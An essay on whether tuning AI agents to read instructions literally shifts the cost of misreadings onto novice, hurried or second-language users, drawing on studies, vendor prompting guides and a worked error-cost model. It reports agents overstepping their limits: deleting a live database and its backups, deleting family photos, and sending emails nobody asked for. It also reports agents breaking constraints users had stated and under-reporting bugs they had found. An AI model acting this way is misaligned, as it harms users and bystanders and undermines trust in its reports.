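# Who bears the cost when AI agents are tuned for expert instruction-writers

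## What instructions leave out and what a misreading costs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps. People direct agents in ordinary written language, and some write much more complete and exact instructions than others. A misreading occurs when the agent takes an instruction in a different sense from the one the user meant, and so does something other than what the user wanted. A model tuned to do just what the words state suits people who write exact instructions, but it may leave everyone else with more misreadings to find and repair. The evidence on whether it does is scattered across research on software engineering, interface design and economics.

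A hardware dealer and a florist each keep price lists in a folder shared with their staff, and each wants to delete the retail lists from before 2026. Both folders also hold old wholesale lists, which have to stay because the shops' bookkeepers still check trade customers' accounts against them. The hardware dealer writes, "In Shared/Prices, delete the retail price lists dated before 1 January 2026. Keep every wholesale list, whatever its date." The florist writes, "clean up the old price lists".

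Both messages reach the model through a harness, the software that supplies the model with context, runs its tools and determines when it may stop or ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle for programming agents in which the model proposes a command or a file edit, the harness carries it out and reports the result, and the model proposes its next step, until nothing remains to be done in that turn. For the florist, that might mean listing the folder, reading a few files, and then deleting or moving some of them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* places the decision about when to stop in the harness. By the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing "an agent" means testing the harness and model together. The harness matters for the florist because Ji and colleagues found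 that one model asked questions about three times as often in its maker's own harness as in another. They suspect the reason is that the maker's harness offers a ready-made tool for asking.

### Goal, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of agent tests built around incomplete requests, sorts what an agent needs to know into goal, context and constraints. The goal is the final state the user wants, including what counts as finished. Context is the files, sources and surroundings the work depends on. Constraints are the limits on the work, such as what the agent may open, what needs approval and what it must preserve. Other schemes use narrower categories. For example, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the location of files and data as a separate category.

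The florist's six-word message is unclear or incomplete on all of these. "Clean up" could mean delete, archive or merge duplicates. "Old" could mean dated before this year or replaced by a newer list. The florist also didn't name a folder or mention the wholesale lists.

Some of those gaps are ambiguities, where the wording supports several reasonable readings, and others are omissions, where the information is simply absent. Goal, context and constraints can each fail in either way, as variants of the florist's request show:

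| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clean up the old price lists" (delete, archive or merge?) | "Have a look at the old price lists" (no result named) |
| Context | "Delete the old price lists" (old by date, or replaced by a newer one?) | "Delete the lists from before the changeover" (and no file gives its date) |
| Constraints | "Keep anything important" | No word about the wholesale lists |

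An instruction with a gap of either kind is underspecified, in the broad sense that Huang and colleagues use. (Some authors keep the word for missing information only.)

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity tends to be easier to spot than missing information, because the competing readings are there in the request, while missing information leaves no trace. That fits the example of the wholesale lists, where a careful reader could query "old" but nothing in the six words hints at a bookkeeper. Pu and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. They removed information from complete tasks, sometimes deleting a phrase and sometimes replacing it with a vague one such as "the file". The vague phrases often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas agents sometimes noticed that information was missing when the phrase was deleted.

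A gap in an instruction is obvious when nobody could act without filling it, but easy to miss when the instruction reads as complete. Missing constraints are nearly always easy to miss. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents finished 77.5% of runs when the request left out the constraints, about as many as with full instructions, but every one of those finished runs broke a constraint the user had not stated.

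A gap does no harm, though, if the agent can fill it from its surroundings. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened task and classed an omission as benign when every run still reached the right result. Six words might be enough if the florist had one folder with only retail lists in it. The hardware dealer's message also has gaps. "Dated" could refer to the date printed on the list or the date the computer last saved the file, and copying files to a new machine can change the saved date.

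### Reading literally, inferring, asking

An agent that meets a gap can read the instruction literally, infer the intent, or ask.

Literal reading means doing what the words state, without extending or correcting them. For the florist, an agent that reads this way removes every price list except the current ones, including wholesale lists, because the message makes no exception for them. The agent still has to choose a meaning for "clean up", because the phrase has several ordinary meanings and literal reading doesn't settle which one applies.

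Intent inference means acting on what the user probably meant, judging from wording and context. The agent might see that somebody opened a wholesale list last week and leave those lists alone, or it might just as well see newer wholesale lists beside the old ones and treat the old ones as clutter. The result depends on details in the folder that the florist never thought of as instructions.

A clarifying question is one the agent asks the user about the task before it acts or continues. The agent could ask the florist whether to delete or archive, what cutoff date to use, and whether to keep anything. He can answer the first two immediately. The third helps only if he remembers what the bookkeeper does with the wholesale lists, because the agent cannot learn from him what he does not know.

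The hardware dealer, by contrast, gets what she wants from a literal reading. An agent that infers too freely might keep a 2025 retail list because it "looks in use", overriding her clear instruction. An agent that asks what to keep would make her repeat herself.

In practice the responses overlap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines agents that write research reports, distinguishes between asking about a gap, stating an assumption before going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. Whether the agent states its assumption matters a lot to the florist, because "I took 'old' to mean before 2026" gives him something to check. Ji and colleagues also count agents that refuse, or that stop after a plan or a dry run, though their main finding is that agents given vague instructions guess.

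Product makers have built some of the protection into the harness and left some to the user. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an agent that works in a folder on the user's computer, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) warned that Claude might misinterpret instructions and advised users to give "very clear guidance" about actions such as deleting files. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the product now always requires the user's permission before it permanently deletes anything. That would give the florist a chance to stop the deletion, but his approval would not show that the agent had understood him, because he can click "Allow" without recognising the wholesale lists among the file names. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals may be sound, but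 the rate does not suggest that users read the prompts closely. Anthropic's example of a file-tidying request lists rules for what to keep, archive or delete, which the florist left out, under "Optional context".

### The costs and who pays them

The most visible burden of precision is the time the user spends writing before anything happens. The hardware dealer had to look up the folder, settle on a date and think of the exception. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this choice. Each user either decides how much to tell an AI, minimising the effort of explaining plus the mismatch in the result, or does the job alone with a fixed amount of effort. In the model, people whose preferences lie near the average accept the default output, people with more unusual preferences put more effort into explaining, and the most unusual work without the AI.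 People between the common and the most unusual get the largest mismatches. The model assumes that the AI's output is functionally correct, so it covers differences in taste, not deleted files. But a short request can be a reasonable choice in both cases. The florist may be saving two minutes by taking a risk that usually turns out fine.

Answering an agent's questions also takes time, and that burden again falls on the user. Pu and colleagues divide it into the interruption, the delay while the work waits, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. A florist with a customer at the counter feels the interruption most, and if he does not see the question until evening, the job waits all day.

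Other errors are noticed, and somebody has to repair them. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) propose judging work with language models by who has to detect and correct misunderstandings. In the 16 interviews behind their framework, practitioners said this work fell largely to humans. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this with much more data. It analysed 20,574 recorded sessions between software developers and coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the agent wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not harm the software. The logs show a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it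 corrected itself.

About 27% of the episodes involved a misreading of what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the request had left out something consequential. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. The labels for causes are among the study's less reliable ones, matching expert judgement 72% of the time. In more of the episodes, 38%, agents broke a constraint that the developer had stated outright, so an agent may not follow even the hardware dealer's careful exception. Tang and colleagues found that users do the repairing, but they did not compare developers by skill, so we can't tell from their figures which users do more of it.

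Tang and colleagues could include only episodes in which a developer objected, so their counts leave out errors that nobody noticed. The florist, for example, opens the folder, finds it tidy and moves on. This is an invisible failure, meaning that the result misses what the user needed but nothing in the exchange shows it. The error causes trouble months later, when a trade customer disputes a bill.

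By then the loss falls on the bookkeeper, who wrote no instruction, answered no question and may not know that an agent was ever in the folder. People outside the exchange have also been harmed at larger scale. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test copy of the system deleted the live database and its backups. The instruction had not confined it to the test copy. Car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS lost service. In a domestic case from the AI Incident Database, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, said that he asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and that it deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photos, which Apple's support staff later helped him recover. This loss probably did not come from a misreading, because in a screenshot that Futurism describes,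 the agent attributed it to its own script, which ran a deletion command on a location it had wrongly taken to be empty. The case still shows that the person who gives the instruction may not be the person who stands to lose. Anthropic's help page makes the user responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf, but assigning responsibility does not restore a colleague's lost file.

### Four ways in which users differ

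Writing a complete instruction takes prompting skill, domain knowledge, command of the language and time. A person can have some of these and lack others, so sorting users into experts and novices is too simple. Prompting skill is the ability to state a task so that a model does what the user wants. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the task's subject, here how the shop uses its price lists.

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) give a reason to keep prompting skill and domain knowledge apart. They distinguish the thinking a task requires from a person's mental picture of how the system works. They argue that people often lack an adequate picture of language models and may not know what a model can do, how to instruct it, or what to expect back. They call the distance between an intention and a prompt that would achieve it the "gulf of envisioning".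 *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) holds that narrowing this gulf requires both easier ways for users to guide models and models that understand users better.

The bookkeeper knows which lists matter, but if she has never used an agent, she may not think to mention them, since any colleague would know. A nephew who programs for a living could write the florist a precise instruction that deletes the wholesale lists. An owner who could explain everything in Portuguese may write six words in English. The florist may lack only the time. A clarifying question would probably rescue the bookkeeper's request, but it would do little for the nephew, who doesn't know which lists matter, and it would take up more of the florist's limited time.

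The hypothesis is that novice, second-language and hurried users bear a greater total burden than skilled writers, and that this difference grows when developers tune an agent towards literal reading instead of inferring intent or asking. For one user and one task, the total includes the time spent writing, answering questions and repairing noticed errors, plus the harm from unnoticed errors, including harm to other people. The first group may well have a higher total with any agent, so a difference alone would not show that tuning had an effect. The hypothesis would be wrong if the time that brief writers save made up for their extra repairs, or if agents that infer intent made errors just as often for the same people.

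## How models came to take instructions literally, and how that has shifted

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that some of their new models took instructions more literally than earlier ones. In their advice for later models, the companies rely more on the model to infer what users want, but they still expect users to state their constraints. The hypothesis about who is worse off therefore fits some models better than others.

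### How training can favour literal reading

A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about language but does not make it reliable at carrying out requests. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. Next, in reinforcement learning, people or programs score the model's responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Whether the model reads instructions literally or infers intent depends on which instructions the developers use and which responses score highly.

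Training instructions can be clearer than everyday requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses. The contractors had to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt meant, but skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Asking contractors to infer intent should make a model less literal, but skipping the unclear prompts removes some of the requests where inference matters most.

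Prompts written by specialists could have a stronger effect on how literally models read instructions. If a specialist states everything a training task depends on, a model gains nothing by inferring more than the prompt says, and it may be scored lower for adding something extra. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their guides what mix of prompts they train on.

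Automatic scoring also encourages models to take instructions literally when it checks only what the instruction states. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google built an early test of this kind, IFEval, in 2023. It has about 500 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. The Allen Institute for AI then used similar checks for training. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues gave their model a fixed reward only when a program confirmed that a response met the stated constraints.

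Suppose a florist wants a description of a lily bouquet in under 60 words. Lilies are poisonous to cats, but a response that includes a warning might run to 65 words. Because the program only counts words, that response would get no reward, while one without the warning would get the full reward. Over many such examples, a model could learn that it is rewarded for meeting the stated limit and not for thinking about the customer.

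Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that most models had learned IFEval's small set of constraints too narrowly and did much worse on unfamiliar ones. Their replacement test, IFBench, has 58 new constraints. Training with automatic rewards improved scores, but they also saw signs that models trained this way put the constraint ahead of the rest of the request.

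Automatic checks can also reward a model for inferring what the user intended. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* includes the prompt behind the model's best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source software. The prompt includes a warning that hidden tests exist and an instruction to think about the original intent. When a hidden test covers something the problem report left out, a model scores better by working out what the reporter needed. The effect of automatic scoring therefore depends on whether someone wrote checks for the unstated requirements.

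Feedback from developers is the best-documented of these influences. A company that sends the same prompt thousands of times a day wants the same kind of answer each time, and one extra sentence can break the program that reads the output. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* that developers' feedback had shaped the categories of its internal instruction-following test, which included keeping to a format, avoiding forbidden behaviour and carrying out steps in order. OpenAI also reported that the model scored 87.4% on IFEval, against 81.0% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement shows what OpenAI measured and whom it consulted, but not how much any one source of training contributed to literal reading.

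### From GPT-4.1 to Claude Opus 4.8

OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and more literally than its predecessors, which inferred intent more freely. It adds that if the model does something unexpected, one firm clarifying sentence is almost always enough to correct it. That helps a user who notices the problem in time, but a florist who finds out months later that the wholesale lists are gone can't recover them by clarifying the instruction.

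OpenAI also recommends three reminders for agents built on GPT-4.1: keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, and plan before each tool call. Adding them raised the model's score on OpenAI's internal run of SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. A developer can put the reminders in a system prompt, a product's standing instructions to the model, so that every user benefits. Someone using the model without such a product would have to know to add them.

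Anthropic took a similar direction with Claude 4 in 2025. In its guide to the Claude 4 models up to Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic says it trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations. Customers who liked the way older models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. One example in the guide contrasts "Create an analytics dashboard" with a longer request that also asks for as many relevant features as possible. Anthropic labels the short request "less effective", although it is clear. A user who has never seen the fuller dashboard may not realise there is more to ask for.

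Claude models did not become steadily more restrained after that. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide to current models, says that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tended to create extra files and build in flexibility that nobody had asked for.

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, takes instructions literally where earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. Prompts written for earlier models could therefore give unexpected results, and Anthropic told users to re-tune their prompts and harnesses. Anthropic presented the change as a consequence of better instruction following, so literal reading may have been a by-product of the training rather than its aim.

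The description of the next model is the most explicit. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests the user did not make. Someone who wants the same formatting throughout a document should specify that it applies to every section, "not just the first one". This literalness is strongest at lower effort, a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a response and therefore affects speed and price. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes that model in nearly the same words.

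### Who gains from a literal model

Anthropic says that the literalness of Opus 4.8 brings precision. It says the model generally does better in software that calls it with carefully tuned prompts, in structured extraction (pulling fixed items such as dates and prices out of documents), and in automated pipelines whose developers want predictable behaviour.

All of these involve repetition, so the time spent on careful writing is spread over many runs. A developer who spends an hour tuning a prompt for 10,000 runs has spent about a third of a second per run. The developer can also try the prompt on sample documents, find the misreadings and rewrite it before any customer is affected. The florist tidies his price lists once, so all the time he puts into a careful instruction goes toward a single run, and his first attempt is the one that deletes the files.

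Anthropic does not say that anyone else does worse, and it does not compare users by skill. Some inexperienced users probably gain from literal models, because they use products whose makers have written careful prompts for them. But the maker of a file-tidying product cannot know that one florist's bookkeeper still needs the shop's old wholesale lists. A well-tuned system prompt might tell the agent to check before deleting anything, but the lists are then safe only if the florist remembers that the bookkeeper needs them.

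Even specialists can get worse results when a model starts to follow instructions more literally. Anthropic gives the example of a model that reviews code for bugs. Many teams tell the reviewer to "only report high-severity issues" or "don't nitpick". According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 might investigate the code as thoroughly as earlier models and find the bugs, then leave out those it considers too minor to report under those instructions. The team would see fewer bugs reported and might conclude that the new model was worse at finding them.

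Suppose some code contains 20 bugs, five of them severe. An older model finds 12, including all the severe ones, and reports all 12 despite the instruction. The new model finds 16 and reports only the five severe ones. Its recall, the share of all the bugs that it reports, is 25%, whereas the older model's was 60%, even though it found more. (These numbers are invented. Anthropic gives none for this effect, and it says only that the drop may happen.)

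Whether this counts as a misreading depends on what the team meant. If it wanted only severe bugs, the new model is following the instruction and the older one was ignoring it. If "don't nitpick" was a remark about tone, added years ago because the reviews were tiresome, the team has lost 11 useful reports. It may not notice, because code with unreported bugs looks the same in a review as bug-free code.

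Anthropic recommends asking the model for every issue, with a severity and confidence level for each, and filtering the list in a separate step. If a team wants the model to filter the list itself, Anthropic advises defining the bar concretely, for example as any bug that could cause a test failure. It also advises trying new wording on test cases. A professional team can do all of this, but it needs to know that the model now interprets instructions differently. An occasional user who has learned to add "keep it brief" to every request may run into the same problem without test cases or release notes to explain it.

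### The case for literal reading

Literal reading can help users as well as software companies. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents often break constraints that developers have stated outright. A model that stops skipping parts of an instruction should break them less often, which would help a novice who has written one clear rule as much as an expert who has written ten.

Errors are also easier to trace when an agent reads instructions predictably. If it formats only the first section of a document, the user can see that the instruction didn't mention the others. When an agent infers intent from the files around it, the same instruction may work one day and fail the next because somebody has added a file, leaving the user with nothing in the wording to correct.

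Inferring intent can also mean disregarding what people say. An agent that infers intent will often guess what most people would want, so a person with an unusual wish, who could well be a novice, has to rely on the words to get it. If the model treats an odd but deliberate request as a mistake and "corrects" it, the user has to argue for something that was already clear.

Finally, a literal agent should take fewer actions that nobody requested. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6, without guidance, might delete files or post to outside services. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to a later and more capable model, says that Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for or makes a precautionary code backup. The florist would have welcomed an unrequested backup, but perhaps not an email to his trade customers.

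None of this makes literal reading safe when the instruction itself is incomplete, as the florist's is.

### The turn towards inferred intent

By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's advice had changed. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the outcome and let the model choose how to reach it. OpenAI explains that older prompts often specified too much of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra detail can lead to "overly mechanical answers".

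OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* goes further and says the model is better at inferring the user's underlying goal and how much work the user expects, so users often don't need to prescribe every step. In a sample of internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and advises developers to check them on their own tasks.

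Anthropic gives similar advice for its Claude 5 models. A brief instruction can now steer most of Fable 5's behaviour, and Anthropic says detailed instructions written for earlier models can make its output worse. The company recommends explaining the reason for a request and who the result is for. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models.

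The short prompts in these guides are mostly the work of people who started with a long one. OpenAI tells developers to begin with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same tests after each change to find out which parts matter. The florist wrote only six words because he was busy, so the guides don't show that a message like his is now good enough.

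The guides also relax only some of the demands on the user. OpenAI still wants users to provide domain context, hard constraints, limits on what the model may do without approval, and criteria for success, and to say when the model should ask about an important ambiguity. The main thing they can leave out is the list of steps. The florist never wrote any steps, and the wholesale lists are a hard constraint, which OpenAI still expects the user to supply.

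Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* gives similar advice for ordinary office work. It compares the model to a highly capable colleague and has the user explain the situation, agree on what a strong result looks like, and then let the model work. The user then spends less time checking each step. This suits users who can describe a good result, but with less checking, those who can't have fewer chances to catch a misreading before it does damage.

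Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the gaps in a prompt "unknowns" and says that Claude fills them with its best guess of what the user wants. In The Decoder's *Anthropic developer shares prompting tips for Fable 5*, Anthropic developer Thariq Shihipar says Fable 5 is the first model whose output quality is limited by the user's ability to clarify these unknowns. This is one developer's impression from coding, but if he is right, better models could widen the gap between users even while handling careless wording better, because the quality of the result would depend more on what each user knows to mention.

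Models that infer intent can still read some instructions literally. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model can add steps that nobody requested, yet it may also take "only report high-severity issues" literally and report less. Because the same model can err in both directions, a label such as "literal" may not predict how it will treat the florist's message.

### Which models still fit the premise

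There is clear evidence that GPT-4.1, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were tuned to take instructions literally, because their makers describe them that way. For later models, the description fits less well or the evidence is weaker.

| Model | What its maker says about reading instructions | Effort setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | More literal than its predecessors | None; it does not reason before answering |
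| Claude Opus 4.7 | Takes instructions literally where earlier models read loosely | Anthropic ties the change to no particular level |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Literal; do not infer requests the user didn't make | Most literal at lower levels; Sonnet 5 defaults to high |
| Claude Fable 5 | Handles ambiguity well; brief instructions usually suffice | Anthropic recommends high for most tasks |
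| Claude Opus 5 | May widen a task, but may take a limit on reporting literally | Defaults to high |
| GPT-5.6 | Better at inferring the underlying goal | Defaults to medium |

It is unclear how literally Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, take instructions. Anthropic's index of its model guides lists literal instruction following as a topic only for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Its absence from the newer models' entries does not show that they interpret instructions more freely, because most entries list only differences from an earlier model. In general advice that covers all of these models, Anthropic describes its latest models as "trained for precise instruction following" and advises users who want more than the task strictly requires to ask for it.

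Comparing how literally two models read instructions requires knowing their effort levels, not just their names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the default as medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2, so a developer who switches between them without choosing a level changes the effort as well as the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says the levels have been recalibrated, so "medium" no longer means the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. It suggests starting at medium for well-specified agent tasks and moving to high for harder or longer ones. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 read instructions more literally at low effort. If that still happens, a product set to medium to save money could serve vague requests worse than the same model would at high.

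Older models also remain in use. If Fable 5.2's safety filters decline a request, a developer can have the system retry it automatically, but only on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5 can pass some declined requests to Sonnet 5. This affects few ordinary tasks, but a user of a current model may sometimes get an answer from a more literal one.

Developers can also change how literally a model takes instructions. Anthropic offers a sample system prompt paragraph for telling the model to infer the most useful likely action when intent is unclear, and another for telling it to hold back until the user clearly asks for changes. Whoever writes the system prompt makes this choice, so two people can send the same words to the same model through different products and have them handled differently.

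### What the companies say they want

Both companies have published broader statements of how their models should behave, and both statements ask for more than literal reading. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training its general-access models, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed.

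In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the change. OpenAI wants models to serve what people value, within limits it sets, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. It made the change because, in its view, more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

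On this view, the words of an instruction are strong evidence of intent, but not the only evidence. The hardware dealer's instruction leaves almost no doubt about what she wants, and an agent would need a very good reason to depart from it. The florist's intent is much less clear from the instruction alone, so the agent would have to look for other evidence or ask.

But a stated aim does not show how a model behaves. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 says it "adheres well to its constitution", while Anthropic's prompting guide says the same model does not infer requests users didn't make. The two statements may be compatible, since declining to invent extra requests is different from misunderstanding the request at hand. The assessment's summary also covers destructive actions, refusals and honesty, among other things, and a model could do well on all of them and still misjudge what a florist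 means by "old". Anthropic had published the constitution, with its stated aim of avoiding overly literal readings, about three months before it released Opus 4.7, which it described as literal.

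## How one reading policy divides errors between users

A company that builds an agent usually has to choose one way for it to read every user's instructions. That choice affects how many errors the agent makes and which users get them, as a small calculation can show. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how real agents or users behave.

### Counting the errors

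Suppose an agent serves both expert and novice prompters, and the wording matches the intent in 95% of expert requests but only 60% of novice requests. If the agent always reads requests literally, it errs only on the mismatched ones, which are 5% of expert requests and 40% of novice requests.

Now suppose another agent infers intent. It works out what the user meant in 70% of the mismatches but misreads 6% of the requests that were right as written. Out of 100 expert requests, it gets 1.5 of the 5 mismatches and 5.7 of the 95 good requests wrong, for a total of 7.2 errors. Out of 100 novice requests, it gets 12 of the 40 mismatches and 3.6 of the 60 good requests wrong, for a total of 15.6 errors.

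Switching an agent from reading instructions literally to inferring what users mean removes about 24 errors per 100 novice requests and adds about two per 100 expert requests. A company that got most of its feedback from experts would hear that the change had made its agent worse.

In general, let *m* be the share of requests whose wording doesn't match the intent, *r* the share of those that the inferring agent repairs, and *b* the share of good requests that it spoils. Then:

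literal error rate = *m*

inferring error rate = *m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*b*

Literal reading makes fewer errors when *m* is below *b*/(*b* + *r*), which is 7.9% with the numbers above. It therefore makes fewer errors for experts, whose mismatch rate is 5%, but more for novices, whose rate is 40%. The same threshold applies to the average mismatch rate of a mixed group, so literal reading makes fewer errors overall only when novices send less than about 8.3% of requests.

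The result for novices holds across a wide range of assumed repair rates. If the agent still spoils 6% of good requests, novices see fewer errors as long as it repairs more than 9% of the mismatches. The result for experts is much more sensitive to the assumed rates. If the agent spoiled fewer than 3.7% of good requests instead of 6%, inference would be better for experts too, and the two groups would no longer want different agents.

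The calculation also assumes that the agent infers equally well for everyone, which is doubtful. It may guess wrong less often for an expert, whose wording is exact, than for a novice, whose few words give it less to work from. For an omission like the florist's wholesale lists, the repair rate could be close to zero.

### What the errors cost

A user who catches an error early loses much less time than one who misses it. Suppose a user loses 5 minutes to a caught error and 60 to a missed one, and that experts catch 80% of errors and novices 30%. An expert then loses an average of 16 minutes per error, and a novice 43.5. The catch rates are invented, like the other figures here, though studies of recorded use have measured who notices failures.

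| Per 100 requests | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with literal reading | 5 | 40 |
| Errors with inference | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Minutes lost with literal reading | 80 | 1,740 |
| Minutes lost with inference | 115 | 679 |

Compared with literal reading, inference takes 35 more minutes of the experts' time and saves the novices 1,061 minutes. Literal reading takes less time on average only when novices send fewer than about 3% of requests.

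With these inputs, novices lose more than experts under either policy, and the gap is about three times as wide under literal reading. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the result is not evidence for it because the inputs were chosen rather than measured. The table also leaves out the time people save by writing less. To close the gap with experts, novices would have to save nearly 17 minutes of writing per request with the literal agent, or nearly 6 with the inferring one.

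Helping novices notice errors would reduce their losses about as much as changing how the agent reads instructions. If novices caught 80% of errors, as the experts do, they would lose 640 minutes with the literal agent instead of 1,740. With an inferring agent, they lose 679 minutes if they still miss most of its errors. With both improvements, they would lose 250.

### When literal reading serves novices better

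Wrong guesses can be harder to notice than literal misreadings, but the calculation so far has treated them as equally noticeable. Suppose the florist writes, "add the spring prices to the list". A literal agent puts them in a new column beside the winter prices. The florist sees two columns of prices and immediately knows something is wrong. An inferring agent guesses that he wants the winter prices replaced, and where a flower has no spring price, it raises the winter price by the average increase. That list looks finished, so he may sell at made-up prices for weeks.

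If every literal misreading were that obvious and made a novice lose 10 minutes, novices would lose 400 minutes to 40 misreadings per 100 requests. With the inferring agent, they would still lose 679 minutes. Literal reading would then serve novices better, even though it made more than twice as many errors. It would remain better for them as long as they lost less than about 17 minutes to the average literal misreading.

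Literal reading loses less time here only if the inferring agent, when it fails, tends to replace odd-looking results with plausible wrong ones. Of that agent's 15.6 errors, 12 are mismatches that it didn't repair. If it followed the words in those cases, the errors would be as obvious as the literal agent's and would add up to 120 minutes of lost time. The 3.6 good requests that it spoiled would add another 157, for a total of 277 minutes, and inference would again lose less time than literal reading.

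With the deleted wholesale lists, by contrast, the literal misreading is the hard one to see. Literal errors are probably easier to spot when they leave something strange on the page than when they remove something.

A fuller comparison needs a cost for each kind of error. Let *L* be the average cost of a literal misreading, *F* the cost of a mismatch that the inferring agent fails to repair, and *G* the cost of a good request that it spoils. Literal reading is cheaper for a group of users when

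*mL* < *m*(1 − *r*)*F* + (1 − *m*)*bG*

Prompting skill mainly affects *m*. The three costs depend largely on whether the user notices the error in time, which may depend more on domain knowledge than on prompting skill. A bookkeeper who writes poor prompts could still be the first to notice that a wholesale list is missing. The mix of users matters only to a company that must pick one policy for all of them.

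### Formal results on obedience and inference

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found a similar trade-off in robots before language-model agents existed. The paper models a person who knows what she wants and gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and acts on the estimate. It proves that if the second robot correctly models how people choose orders, its best policy never does worse on average than obedience. The two policies are the same only for a person who always gives the best order.

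In the long run, people who give the worst orders gain the most from a robot that infers what they want, which agrees with the invented figures for novices. But mistaken orders are poorer evidence of a person's wishes, so the robot learns about them more slowly, and at first they may gain less than others. That matters for the florist, who sends only one message.

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models of people left out something the person cared about. The inferring robot could then do worse than the obedient one, so the paper recommends that robots err on the side of obedience until their models of people improve. An agent that doesn't know bookkeepers use old wholesale lists is in much the same position as the inferring robot. However, the paper's obedient robot receives a definite order each time, and "clean up" is not a definite order.

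In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot does more harm by wrongly assuming that a person is trying to teach it or by wrongly assuming that she isn't. In their example, the robot watches someone walk and must work out whether it is allowed on the grass. If she is trying to teach the robot, keeping to the pavement is a strong sign that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have stepped on it to show that it was allowed. If she is just walking somewhere, which the paper calls "literal" behaviour, keeping to the pavement is much weaker evidence.

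In any task where the person and robot share a goal, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes she is an ordinary walker. The proof has two steps. First, when the robot expects an ordinary walker, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because her teaching is aimed at that robot. Second, when the person is not teaching, no robot can do better than one that expects an ordinary walker.

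They then tested the idea on recorded moves by 60 online participants in a grid game. The robot that assumed no teaching did slightly better even with participants who had been told to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation reduces performance more for the robot that expects teaching. They found some support for this in the data.

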